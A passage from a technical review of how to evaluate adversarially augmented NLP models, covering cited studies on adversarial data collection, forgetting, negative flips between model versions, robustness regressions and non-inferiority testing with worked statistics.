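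The model trained on the edited data did worse than both of the others on a challenge set that appends "and false is not true" to each hypothesis. The size of the training set can't explain this, because the larger ordinary set did not cause the same loss. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened an existing association between negation words and the label "contradiction".

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned people to write either ordinary questions or adversarial ones meant to fool a BERT or ELECTRA model. Everyone saw passages from the same pool of 10,000 and wrote five questions for each. The adversarial writers earned 75 cents per passage, plus 15 cents for each question that fooled the model. Random assignment matters because people who choose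 to write adversarial questions might differ from other writers in skill or interests.

For each passage, the researchers counted how many questions had fooled the model and took equally many from two other sources: everything the adversarial writers had produced for that passage, and the ordinary questions. This gave three sets of 11,300 questions for BERT. They added each set to 23,100 original training questions and trained ten times on each combination. The table gives BERT-large's exact-match scores, the percentage of answers that match the reference word for word:

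| Test questions | Original data only | With questions that fooled BERT | With random questions from adversarial writers | With ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original development set | 73.3 | 72.2 | 72.5 | 72.1 |
| New questions that fooled BERT | 0.0 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 33.4 |
| SQuAD | 32.5 | 47.6 | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| TriviaQA | 16.8 | 21.9 | 28.6 | 30.9 |
| SearchQA | 11.3 | 8.7 | 11.2 | 13.6 |
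| DROP | 7.8 | 19.9 | 21.4 | 19.4 |

In the first row, the score on the original task fell by 1.1 points after adversarial training and by 1.2 after training with ordinary questions, so the adversarial content was probably not to blame. Without the last column, which gives the results for ordinary questions, the loss would look like an effect of that content. On SQuAD, adding the questions that fooled BERT raised the score by 15.1 points, but adding ordinary questions raised it by 24.5. On SearchQA, the adversarial content does seem to have caused a loss, since the score fell with those questions and rose with ordinary ones.

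Sometimes the added data and its adversarial content both lower a score. RoBERTa's SearchQA score fell from 39.7 to 28.2 when its training data included questions that had fooled BERT, and to 36.0 when it included ordinary questions instead. Ordinary data therefore accounts for 3.7 points of the 11.5-point loss, and the adversarial content for the other 7.8.

In the second row, ordinary questions produced most of the apparent repair. This is partly because the original model was bound to score zero on a test containing only questions it got wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the same original data with no repair, scored 7.3 on those questions. An evaluator who collects the original model's failures and counts how many the modified model gets right will therefore overstate the effect of the training unless they also run the control models on the same test.

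Kaushik and colleagues found that adversarial training usually helped on other adversarial questions, including in most comparisons on DROP, whose writers also worked against a model. On most of the other datasets, training on ordinary questions worked better. The incentive to fool BERT had changed what people asked about. Each development set had 1,130 questions. In the ordinary set, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 50 and 159 in the set that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at questions about dates and people, so writers chose other subjects, and the training data had fewer of the kinds of questions found in other datasets.

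### A repair with no loss on MNLI

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) had more success with a much smaller addition. They took sentences from MNLI and swapped the subject and object. For example, they paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled the second as not following from the first. They added varying numbers of these pairs to MNLI, up to 1,215, and trained BERT 15 times for each amount, using the 100 earlier runs as the baseline.

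Accuracy on the HANS pairs where the overlap rule fails rose from 28% to 73%, and accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Accuracy also rose on sentence structures that the new pairs did not contain, such as relative clauses (from 33% to 83%). As a control, Min and colleagues added sentence pairs with shuffled words and random labels. This produced no reliable improvement, so adding strange sentences was not enough.

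But the repair also introduced new errors. On the HANS pairs where the overlap rule gives the right answer (there are none for subject and object swaps), accuracy fell from 96% to 77%. Before the training, BERT almost always recognized that a passive sentence such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors". Afterward, it got only 67% of these cases right.

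MNLI accuracy could hardly have revealed this, because only about 0.55% of MNLI's training examples are entailments in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. If the development set has the same share, about 54 of its 9,815 examples are of this kind. A 19-point fall in accuracy on those examples would add about ten errors, lowering overall accuracy by about 0.1 points.

The labels of the new pairs may explain this result. All the swapped pairs were labeled "does not follow", so BERT could partly fit them by predicting that label more often for any pair with the same words. Min and colleagues also tried a mixture that included passive rewrites, some of which do follow from the original sentence. With 405 added pairs, accuracy with the mixture stayed at 92% where the overlap rule works and reached 64% where it fails, compared with 77% and 71% for swapped pairs alone. An evaluator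 should therefore check whether the repair data includes similar-looking inputs with the opposite label.

### Forgetting and the mixture of old and new data

A network trained only on new examples can lose abilities it already had, because the updates that fit the new examples also change parameters that those abilities depend on. Researchers call this forgetting. The usual remedy is to include some of the old data in the new training.

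Malon, Li and Kruus (2022), in *Fast Few-shot Debugging for NLU Test Suites*, measured how well this works when a developer has only ten examples of a fault. They report two scores for every repair. Debugging accuracy is the share of unseen examples of the fault that the model now gets right, and original accuracy is its score on the original test set. Their own method chooses the old examples that the repair has put at risk:

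1. Fine-tune the original model on the ten new examples until it gets them all right.
2. Search the original training data in random order for 20 examples that the original model got right and the fine-tuned one gets wrong.
3. Return to the original model and fine-tune it on all 30 examples together.

They tried this on five HANS templates with a BERT model trained on MNLI. Averaged over the five, the results in percent are:

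| Training data | Debugging accuracy | Original accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 0.3 | 83.8 |
| Ten new examples only | 98.6 | 81.2 |
| Ten new examples and 20 old ones at risk | 97.2 | 83.7 |
| Ten new examples mixed into all of MNLI | 40.3 | 83.5 |
| New and old examples in equal parts | 95.6 | 83.6 |

Training on the new examples alone repaired the fault but lowered the MNLI score by 2.6 points, more than the gap between the best and worst of the 100 BERT runs. Adding each new example to MNLI once prevented most of the forgetting, but ten examples among nearly 400,000 were too few for BERT to learn from reliably. Mixing new examples and MNLI data in equal parts, with the ten new examples repeated many times, repaired the fault and prevented most of the forgetting. AdaTest uses the same ratio. Both mixtures require retraining on the full dataset. In a test on one template,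 this took about three and a half hours for the simple mixture and an estimated seven for equal parts. The 30-example method took 25 seconds.

Mixing old examples into the training data doesn't always prevent a loss of original accuracy. On one set of tests for a film-review classifier, the 30-example method raised debugging accuracy from 61.6% to 77.7% but lowered original accuracy from 92.5% to 88.5%. Training on the ten new examples alone lowered original accuracy only to 91.5%. The mixing ratio therefore needs testing for each repair, and the control models should use the same schedule, with ordinary examples in place of the adversarial ones.

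Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, studied mixing ordinary data with test examples, using much larger sets of tests for sentiment, paraphrase and reading comprehension. Some models fine-tuned only on test examples passed the tests but failed catastrophically on ordinary data. Including ordinary data in fine-tuning prevented this and raised scores on kinds of test the models had not trained on.

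### Keeping repair data out of the tests

If a developer trains a model on a test set, a high score on that set may only mean that the model remembers the answers. Malon and colleagues therefore kept four sets that shared no examples: the original training data, the ten repair examples, the original test set and a test set for the repair.

Test examples must be separate from the repair examples, but that isn't sufficient if both come from the same template. In the HANS experiments, the ten repair examples and the 990 test examples did. One HANS template, "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]", produces sentences such as "The lawyer by the actor ran". A model that has seen ten such sentences can recognize the pattern in the other 990, even if it has learned nothing about grammar in general. Debugging accuracy of 98.6% shows that the model learned the templates, and Malon and colleagues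 call for tests that don't depend on them.

To find out whether a repair extends beyond the training templates, the evaluator has to hold out whole templates. Luz de Araujo and Roth train on all the kinds of test except one, score the model on the missing kind, and repeat this for every kind. In a stricter version, they leave out a whole class of tests at once, such as every test that involves negation. This version is closer to actual use, where people write sentences that no test author thought of.

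When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples from all 30 templates to MNLI, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. They then trained BERT again without some of the templates. It scored 0% on one of the missing templates, passive sentences that entail the hypothesis, although models trained on MNLI alone almost always get these right. The training data still contained many passive sentences that do not entail the hypothesis, so BERT had probably learned to reject entailment for all passive sentences. A random split of the examples would have put both kinds of passive sentence in the training data and hidden the failure.

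Attacks that edit existing text need the same care. If an attack makes ten misspelled versions of one film review, and eight go into the training set and two into the test set, the model can succeed by recognizing the review. It is safer to split the original reviews before generating the variants, so that all versions of a review end up in the same set. Questions about the same paragraph should also stay together.

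Scores on a test set can also be inflated without the set entering the training data. Liu and colleagues stopped fine-tuning when the score on the original development set had not improved for five passes through the data. This sensibly guards against forgetting, but scores on a set that determines when training stops tend to overestimate what the model has kept. Choosing the best of several seeds has the same effect. In the 1,000 BERT-base runs on MRPC, the top 15% on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. An evaluator who picks the best modified model should pick the best control model by the same rule, from the same number of runs, and compare the two on data not used in either choice.

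## Comparing the two models example by example

FreeLB's net loss of about 22 correct answers on MRPC could hide many more new errors, offset by repairs. To count them, an evaluator sorts the test examples into four groups:

| | Modified model right | Modified model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model right | Both right (a) | Negative flip (n) |
| Original model wrong | Positive flip (p) | Both wrong (d) |

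A negative flip is a newly introduced failure, and a positive flip is a repair. With N examples in total, the original model's accuracy is (a + n)/N and the modified model's is (a + p)/N, so

change in accuracy = (p − n) / N

Accuracy stays the same whenever the modified model fixes as many errors as it introduces. The share of negative flips can't exceed the modified model's error rate, because every negative flip is one of its errors. If both models score 86%, negative flips could make up anywhere from 0% to 14% of the test set. At 14%, the modified model would have fixed every error the original made.

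A flip can occur only where the two models answer differently. On new, unlabelled data, the evaluator can therefore run both models and label only the inputs on which they disagree.

### Flips from a new random seed

In software development, a regression is a fault that an update introduces. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, counted regressions in language models by fine-tuning BERT-base on GLUE's classification tasks and then replacing it with BERT-base with a different seed, BERT-large, or one of three relatives of BERT (RoBERTa, ELECTRA and ALBERT). None of these updates involved adversarial examples. The table gives results for two of the updates, in percentage points of each development set, with positive flips calculated from the equation above.

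| Task | New seed: accuracy change | Negative flips | Positive flips | BERT-large: accuracy change | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | +0.96 | 3.36 | 4.32 | +2.59 | 3.16 | 5.75 |
| SST-2 | −0.27 | 2.10 | 1.83 | +1.03 | 1.95 | 2.98 |
| MRPC | 0.00 | 4.17 | 4.17 | +1.72 | 5.88 | 7.60 |
| QQP | −0.20 | 2.32 | 2.12 | +0.35 | 2.82 | 3.17 |
| MNLI | −0.27 | 3.56 | 3.29 | +2.28 | 3.95 | 6.23 |
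| QNLI | −0.42 | 2.35 | 1.93 | +1.46 | 2.64 | 4.10 |
| RTE | −3.97 | 11.43 | 7.46 | −0.72 | 12.27 | 11.55 |

On QQP, BERT-large's rate of negative flips, where an example goes from right to wrong, was eight times its gain in accuracy. Across about 40,000 question pairs, it made roughly 1,130 new errors and fixed roughly 1,270 old ones. Switching to ALBERT produced even more negative flips on most tasks. On MRPC, accuracy rose by 0.24 points, but 6.86% of the examples went from right to wrong.

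The MRPC result for a new seed matters most to anyone evaluating adversarial augmentation. Changing only the seed left accuracy at 86.03%, or 351 correct answers out of 408, but about 17 examples (4.17%) became wrong and another 17 became right. About 334 examples were right under both models, and about 40 were wrong under both. A similar number of new errors in an adversarially trained model would therefore not be enough to show that the adversarial examples caused them.

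The same thing happens with images. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their starting parameters. Both scored 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images, which implies negative flips on about 5.2%.

### Subtracting the control model's flips

Only negative flips beyond those of the control model can be attributed to the adversarial content. The evaluator measures the negative flip rate from the original model to the modified model, then subtracts the rate from the original to the control.

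The number of flips also varies from run to run. Xie and colleagues trained 20 old and 20 new BERT-base models on MRPC and compared all 400 pairs. On half of the development set, the negative flip rate averaged 4.30%, with a standard deviation of 1.53 points.

Suppose the modified model has 26 negative flips on the 408 examples (6.4%) and the control model has 17 (4.2%), a difference of 2.2 points. With one run of each model, the standard deviation of this difference is about 1.53 × √2 = 2.2 points, so the excess could easily be due to chance. If 26 and 17 are averages over five runs each, the standard deviation falls to 1.53 × √(2/5), or about 1.0 point, and chance becomes a much less likely explanation. This calculation is approximate because it uses a standard deviation measured on half the development set and treats the runs as independent.

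The control has to start from the same point as the modified model. Many developers continue training the original model instead of returning to the pre-trained network. The flip rate may then differ from the published ones, but it won't be zero. Yan and colleagues also continued training old image classifiers on more data, and negative flips still appeared.

Several runs also help identify errors that the training caused. The training is a likely cause if all five modified models get an example wrong and all five control models get it right. If two models of each kind get it wrong, the example is probably just hard.

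### Rates with different denominators

The negative flip rate has two definitions, which can give very different numbers. Xie and colleagues and Yan and colleagues divide the negative flips by all the examples. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) divide them by only the examples that the old model got right. On MRPC, where the old model got 86.03% of the examples right, a rate of 4.17% under the first definition becomes 4.17/86.03 = 4.85% under the second.

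The gap widens when the old model is often wrong. Sheng and Lu replaced the chat model Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The old model had answered 951 correctly, and the new one got 277 of those wrong, though overall accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points. Those 277 questions are 29.1% of the old model's correct answers but 9.2% of all the questions.

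Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, use a third figure:

negative flip impact = negative flip rate / new model's error rate

For the MRPC seeds, the share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make is 4.17/13.97, or about 30%. Cai and colleagues studied parsers, programs that turn sentences into grammatical trees or into commands for a voice assistant. When they replaced the base version of a command parser with a large one, accuracy rose by 1.3 points, but a quarter of the large parser's errors were ones the base parser had not made.

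The impact can rise even when an update does no additional harm. If the MRPC update had repaired 30 old errors instead of 17, the new model would have made 44 errors instead of 57. The same 17 negative flips would then have had an impact of 39%. It is therefore safer to report the plain counts alongside the impact.

To compare tasks of different difficulty, Yan and colleagues divide the negative flip rate by the rate that two unrelated models with the same accuracies would produce. On MRPC, unrelated models would have negative flips on 86.03% × 13.97% = 12.0% of the examples. The observed rate of 4.17% is about 35% of that, so the two BERT runs made many of the same errors.

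For tasks with partial credit, the evaluator also has to choose what counts as right. When Cai and colleagues retrained a grammar parser with a new seed, 3.67% of whole-sentence trees flipped from right to wrong, but only 1.55% of the links between words did.

### Finding patterns in the flips

A count of flips doesn't say what kind of input the modified model now gets wrong. Xie and colleagues looked into this with CheckList, a method that generates many test sentences from templates. They wrote ten tests of paraphrase detection, generated 500 sentence pairs for each, and replaced BERT-base with BERT-large. The old model passed seven of the tests almost perfectly. On those, the new model's negative flips were as follows, in percent:

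| Sentence pair | Same meaning? | Negative flips, first seed | Mean of five seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "would reject her" / "would reject him" | No | 13.4 | 12.3 | 16.1 |
| "friendly to Kevin" / "truly friendly to Kevin" | Yes | 13.8 | 59.5 | 34.8 |
| "more courageous" / "more brave" | Yes | 42.3 | 77.0 | 26.2 |
| "do conservatives think" / "according to conservatives" | Yes | 12.5 | 63.2 | 43.4 |
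| "Shannon is proposing to Samantha" / the reverse | No | 47.1 | 70.7 | 20.0 |
| "Jeremy missed the game" / "The game was missed by Jeremy" | Yes | 9.3 | 58.0 | 43.2 |
| "Christian remembers Alyssa" / "Alyssa is remembered by Christian" | Yes | 90.0 | 95.5 | 4.8 |

BERT-large scores higher than BERT-base on both of GLUE's paraphrase tasks, yet it failed nearly every passive sentence about two people. The standard deviations are large because each model tended to pass or fail a whole test, so the result of a single run can be far from the average. For example, the first seed failed 9.3% of the pairs about the missed game, while the average over five seeds was 58.0%.

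On the other three tests, the old model failed almost every case, so few cases could flip from pass to fail. Flip rates of about zero on these tests therefore don't show whether the new model is any good. At least one of the tests may also be faulty, since the example given for it labels "I can become more passive" and "I can become less passive" as having the same meaning. If the test really used that label, faulty labeling explains the old model's 100% error rate on it.

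Ordinary test data has no templates, so the evaluator has to sort the examples. It makes sense to read the negative flips first and remove those whose reference label is wrong. The next step is to tag the remaining examples by features the repair might have affected, such as topic, length, negation or the position of the answer, and check whether flips are unusually common under any tag.

Suppose the original model got 351 examples right, 30 of which contain a negation. If the modified model's 26 negative flips were spread evenly across those 351 examples, about 26 × 30/351 = 2.2 of them would contain a negation. Finding ten would suggest that the training had damaged the handling of negation, especially if only two of the control model's 17 flips contained one. Equal flip totals for the two models wouldn't rule out this damage, because the modified model's flips could still be more concentrated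 in examples with negation.

Sorting the flips by the model's wrong answer also helps. If most flips go to one label, the model has probably learned to give that label too readily. In the AdaTest experiment, for example, the new errors on immigration were negative sentences that the model labeled neutral, which was also the label on its repair examples.

Someone who tests 20 tags at the common 5% threshold should expect about one to look unusual by chance. A suspected cluster therefore needs a second test on newly written examples of the same kind. The totals n and p can also be used to calculate a confidence interval for the change in accuracy.

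### Predicting which answers will flip

Finding flips requires labels, which are often missing once a model is in use. Sheng and Lu tested whether flips could be predicted from anything measurable when a model answers. They studied five updates within families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, using two benchmarks each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They also tested the much larger change from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a boundary case.

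One candidate signal was the new model's confidence in its answer. Others, such as likelihood drift, compared the two models. Both models score the new model's answer token by token, and likelihood drift measures how much more probability the new model assigns to that answer than the old model does. Sheng and Lu evaluated each signal by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen non-flip. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

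Among MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85. On MATH, a set of harder math problems, it scored only 0.57 to 0.68, and adding likelihood drift raised this by 0.06 to 0.08 for three of the five updates. For one update on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, confidence scored 0.42, which is worse than chance, but that result is based on only 17 flips. No signal was best across all tasks and updates, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

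Difficulty for the old model only partly explains flips. The old model's low confidence predicted them fairly well on MMLU-Pro, at 0.74 to 0.84, but much less reliably on mathematics and programming. In earlier work on images, Yan and colleagues also found that flipped examples tended to be uncertain, but that uncertainty did not clearly separate them from the rest.

Most of these scores apply only when the old model's answer is already known to be right. When Sheng and Lu dropped that condition, the AUROC of confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because low confidence also marks questions that both models get wrong, which aren't flips.

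They then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model in three cases. Only one case showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on HumanEval (about three of its 164 problems), and they had chosen the risk signal after seeing the results. In the other two, switching to the old model lost at least as many correct answers as it recovered.

The study covers general version updates. Flips from a narrow adversarial repair might be easier to predict, but until someone shows this, an evaluator needs labelled examples and both models' answers to them.

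### Reducing negative flips

The simplest way to avoid negative flips is to keep the old model, but then nothing improves. Yan and colleagues proposed positive-congruent training, which aims to lower the error rate and the negative flip rate together. Their main method adapts distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of another. It adds this penalty to the ordinary training loss for each example:

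penalty = (α + β · c) × distance between the two models' outputs

Here c is 1 if the old model got the example right and 0 otherwise, so training pushes the new model to imitate the old one more strongly on examples the old one got right. With α = 1 and β = 5, negative flips between two runs of an image classifier fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Ordinary distillation (β = 0) reduced negative flips to 3.90%. β needs tuning, because at β = 20 the negative flip rate was 6.94%, higher than the original 6.44%.

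Combining the outputs of several models in an ensemble also reduces flips, because the quirks of individual runs partly cancel out. Yan and colleagues cut the rate to 1.70% by using 16 classifiers on each side of the update, which took 16 times as much computation.

Xie and colleagues tried both remedies on language models. Their distilled models imitated the old one only on training examples where they were doing worse than it, and each ensemble took a majority vote of five models. These are the negative flip rates in percent:

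| Update from BERT-base | No remedy | Distillation | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seed, MRPC | 4.17 | 1.72 | 1.23 |
| New seed, average of seven tasks | 4.31 | 2.99 | 1.90 |
| BERT-large, MRPC | 5.88 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| BERT-large, average of seven tasks | 4.57 | 2.91 | 3.63 |

Some failures don't show up in the averages. With a new seed, distillation raised the flip rate on MNLI from 3.56% to 4.32%. On the CheckList tests, it roughly halved the flips overall but raised them from 12.3% to 41.2% on the pronoun test. The ensemble helped less on the CheckList tests, possibly because it reduces the variation between runs but doesn't use the old model's answers.

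Choosing one model from several training runs can also reduce negative flips, without the need to run an ensemble. Xie and colleagues trained 20 BERT-base models on MRPC and used half of the development set to choose the one with the fewest negative flips relative to the other 19. On the other half, its average flip rate was 2.79%, compared with 4.30% for an ordinary run and 3.08% for an ensemble. This method takes more compute in training, but the chosen model takes no more to run than any other single model.

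### Losing resistance on individual inputs

An adversarially trained model may resist more attacks on average and still fall to attacks that the original model withstood. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) call an input a robustness negative flip if the attack finds no successful variant of it against the original model but at least one against the new model. To count these flips, the evaluator attacks each model separately, starting from the same inputs and allowing the same amount of change. Reusing the variants made for the original model would miss weaknesses that only the new one has.

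Angioni and colleagues compared seven published image classifiers on 2,000 small pictures. Even when the new model was more robust on average, about 2% to 6% of the pictures were robustness negative flips. They did not compare retrained copies of the same classifier, so we can't tell how many of these flips a new seed alone would cause.

They then fine-tuned the replacement models to reduce flips. The results for one update, in percent, include their own method, robustness-congruent training, which penalizes the new model for departing from the old one on altered pictures that the old one classified correctly:

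| Model | Error, ordinary pictures | Negative flips | Error under attack | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 14.66 | | 41.55 | |
| Replacement | 12.89 | 3.34 | 40.65 | 6.30 |
| With positive-congruent training | 6.77 | 1.20 | 66.10 | 26.10 |
| The same, on adversarial pictures | 9.80 | 2.10 | 47.55 | 10.95 |
| With robustness-congruent training | 11.25 | 2.30 | 40.45 | 6.00 |

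The plain replacement lowered the error under attack by 0.9 points, or 18 pictures. This was the net result of 144 pictures gaining protection and 126 losing it.

Positive-congruent training halved the error rate on ordinary pictures and removed most of the negative flips, but it also destroyed much of the robustness that the update was meant to provide. An evaluator who checked only ordinary pictures would miss that loss. Over the ten updates that Angioni and colleagues tested, positive-congruent training added an average of 11 points of robustness negative flips. Their own method removed only 0.18 points, so its main achievement was to reduce ordinary negative flips without increasing robustness negative flips.

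All of this evidence comes from images, but the count works for text too. With TextFooler, the evaluator would attack the same reviews against both models, with the same search limits, and list the reviews that only the original withstood. A review that the modified model gets wrong before any attack would appear in both counts of flips, so it should be reported separately. Overall attack success rates don't show which reviews are newly vulnerable, or how many. For instance, TextFooler's success rate on Yelp rose two points after A2T training, which could happen with a few newly vulnerable reviews or with many.

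## Deciding whether the original performance was kept

Flip counts show which answers changed, but the developer still has to decide whether the net loss is small enough to count the original performance as kept. Small test sets rarely show a significant difference between the two models' scores, so not finding one does not show that the training did no harm, though people commonly argue that it does. On ten examples, a model could lose two correct answers, a fall of 20 percentage points, and the loss would not be significant under any standard test.

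Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, a copy stored at lower precision to save memory, was as good as the original. None came with a preset limit on how large a loss would count as negligible, and five came with too little information for a reader to check them.

### The non-inferiority test

Medical researchers have the same problem when a new drug is cheaper than the standard one and only has to work about as well, and they use a non-inferiority test. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out this test for prediction models. An ordinary significance test assumes that two models are equally good until the data show otherwise, whereas a non-inferiority test assumes that the new model is unacceptably worse. Too little data therefore leads researchers to reject the new model rather than wrongly conclude that it performs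 about as well.

The test has three steps:

1. Before seeing any results, fix the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that still counts as retention.
2. Run both models on the same test examples and compute the change in accuracy with its 95% confidence interval. Over many repeated experiments, 95% of such intervals would contain the true change.
3. Accept retention only if the lower end of the interval lies above minus the margin.

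With a margin of 1 point, an interval from −0.6 to +0.4 passes and one from −1.4 to +1.8 fails. If the true loss equals the margin, this rule wrongly accepts the model about 2.5% of the time.

The interval comes directly from the flips. Let p be the positive flip rate, q the negative flip rate and n the number of test examples. Give each example a score of +1 for a positive flip, −1 for a negative flip and 0 if nothing changed. The mean score is p − q, which is the change in accuracy. The mean of the squared scores is p + q, so the variance is p + q − (p − q)², and

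standard error = √((p + q − (p − q)²) / n)

95% interval = (p − q) ± 1.96 × standard error

This is a paired standard error, because it compares the two models on each example. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate test sets would ignore that many examples are easy for both models or hard for both. For two BERT runs on MRPC, it would give a standard error of 2.4 points instead of 1.4. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the paired version wherever possible, because it adds precision without any new data.

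### Three worked cases

The table applies the rule to the flip rates that Xie and colleagues measured when they changed only BERT's random seed. Each rate is an average over five seeds, but the table treats it as a single run for illustration. Changes and intervals are in percentage points.

| Task | Examples | Positive flips | Negative flips | Change | 95% interval | Retained within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
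| QQP | 40,430 | 2.12% | 2.32% | −0.20 | −0.41 to +0.01 | Yes |
| MRPC | 408 | 4.17% | 4.17% | 0.0 | −2.8 to +2.8 | Not established |
| RTE | 277 | 7.46% | 11.43% | −4.0 | −9.1 to +1.1 | Not established |

All three intervals include zero, so an evaluator looking for a significant difference would find none and might declare all three abilities intact. Only QQP passes the non-inferiority test. MRPC fails although the two models have the same accuracy, because 408 examples are too few to rule out a loss of nearly 3 points. The RTE result is compatible with anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 1. To show that the loss on RTE is unacceptable, the evaluator would need an interval entirely below −1.

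QQP also has the best evidence of a real loss. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes an exact test that checks only for losses. If two models are equally good, each flip is equally likely to be negative or positive. On QQP, about 938 of 1,795 flips were negative, and equally good models would produce at least that many about 3% of the time. On RTE, about 32 of 53 flips were negative, which would happen about 8% of the time. At the usual 5% threshold, the test flags QQP, the one task that passed. The two results are compatible, because the QQP loss is probably real and very likely smaller than half a point.

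Kübler and colleagues found similar cases when they compressed chat models. A version of Llama 3.3 70B that kept some of its intermediate results at lower precision lost 0.29 points over 20,282 questions, with an interval of about −0.56 to −0.02. The loss is statistically significant but well within a 1-point margin. The same change lowered the score of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 0.79 points, with an interval of about −1.16 to −0.42. That model would fail with a 1-point margin and pass with a 2-point margin, so the evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the results.

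The factor 1.96 comes from assuming that the average of many examples follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that this assumption fails below a few hundred examples and recommends other methods, such as Bayesian intervals. RTE's 277 examples are close to that limit. A better interval would have slightly different ends, but its lower end would be very unlikely to rise from −9.1 to above −1.

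### How many examples the test needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test succeeds when it should. Here, it is the probability that a model with no true loss passes. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%, which requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p + q) / margin²

At MRPC's flip rates and a 1-point margin, the required sample size is 7.85 × 0.0834 / 0.01², or about 6,500 examples, which is 16 times the size of the development set. With the 408 examples available, the smallest margin that gives 80% power is about 4 points.

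The formula assumes that the true change is zero. If the training lowers the score by half a point, only half of the 1-point margin is left for sampling error, and the number of examples needed quadruples from 6,500 to about 26,000. The evaluator only has to label the examples on which the two models disagree, about 550 of the 6,500 at MRPC's flip rates.

The formula doesn't include the difficulty of the task. Singh measured how often compressed models and their originals differed in which questions they got right, then calculated how many questions each benchmark would need for a 2-point margin. MMLU needed 2,164, while GPQA, a set of much harder science questions, needed only 749. GPQA needed fewer because the models typically differed on 4.8% of its questions, compared with 14.0% for MMLU. Singh uses a 90% interval, which lowers the requirement by about a fifth. He presents these counts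 as giving 80% power for an equivalence test, in which the interval must rule out both large gains and large losses. But his formula gives 80% power for each limit separately, and the chance of clearing both is only about 60%. His counts therefore fit a non-inferiority test better, since that test only has to rule out large losses.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, asked whether GLUE's test sets were large enough for the comparisons researchers were making. They collected claims of improvement from 14 papers. They used the predictions of ten strong models to estimate how often two such models agree, then calculated the smallest difference from the best model of May 2020 that each test set could detect with 80% power.

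| Task | Test examples | Smallest detectable difference | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical claimed improvement was too small to detect reliably. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the claimed improvements came from comparisons with adequate statistical power.

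The third column was calculated for improvements, but it also gives roughly the smallest margin each test set can support, because both calculations require about 2.8 standard errors. A claim that adversarial training lowered the MRPC score by less than 1 point is therefore hard to establish, even on the full test set. Comparing two models that disagree more often than the leading models of 2020 did would require an even wider margin.

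Low power also distorts the losses an evaluator does find. When a test set is small, only a large observed difference reaches significance, so significant differences tend to exaggerate the true effect. If a model's score on a small test set falls significantly after adversarial training, the damage is probably real but smaller than it looks. Retesting the model on new examples gives a fairer estimate.

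### Uncertainty from related questions and new training runs

The standard error above assumes that the test examples are independent. Reading-comprehension sets often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. When Miller allowed for this kind of grouping, the standard error of a model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, whose questions share passages, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which translates the same arithmetic problems into several languages. The correction for a difference between two models may be smaller or larger, so the evaluator should calculate it from the flips, treating each passage as one unit.

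Chat models' answers can vary from one run to the next, which adds noise to the comparison. Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model twice with random sampling turned off, and 1.3% of its answers still flipped between right and wrong. Hardware or software changes that should have made no difference flipped up to 2.8%. The cause is rounding error, which can depend on the hardware and on which requests the computer processes together. The original and augmented models should therefore run on the same setup and use the same program to extract the final answer. Singh raised one model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only that program.

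If a model samples its answers at random, asking each question several times makes smaller differences detectable. In Miller's hypothetical example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. But repetition can't make up for a small set of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's predictions from the noise due to the choice of questions, and more answers per question reduce only the prediction noise.

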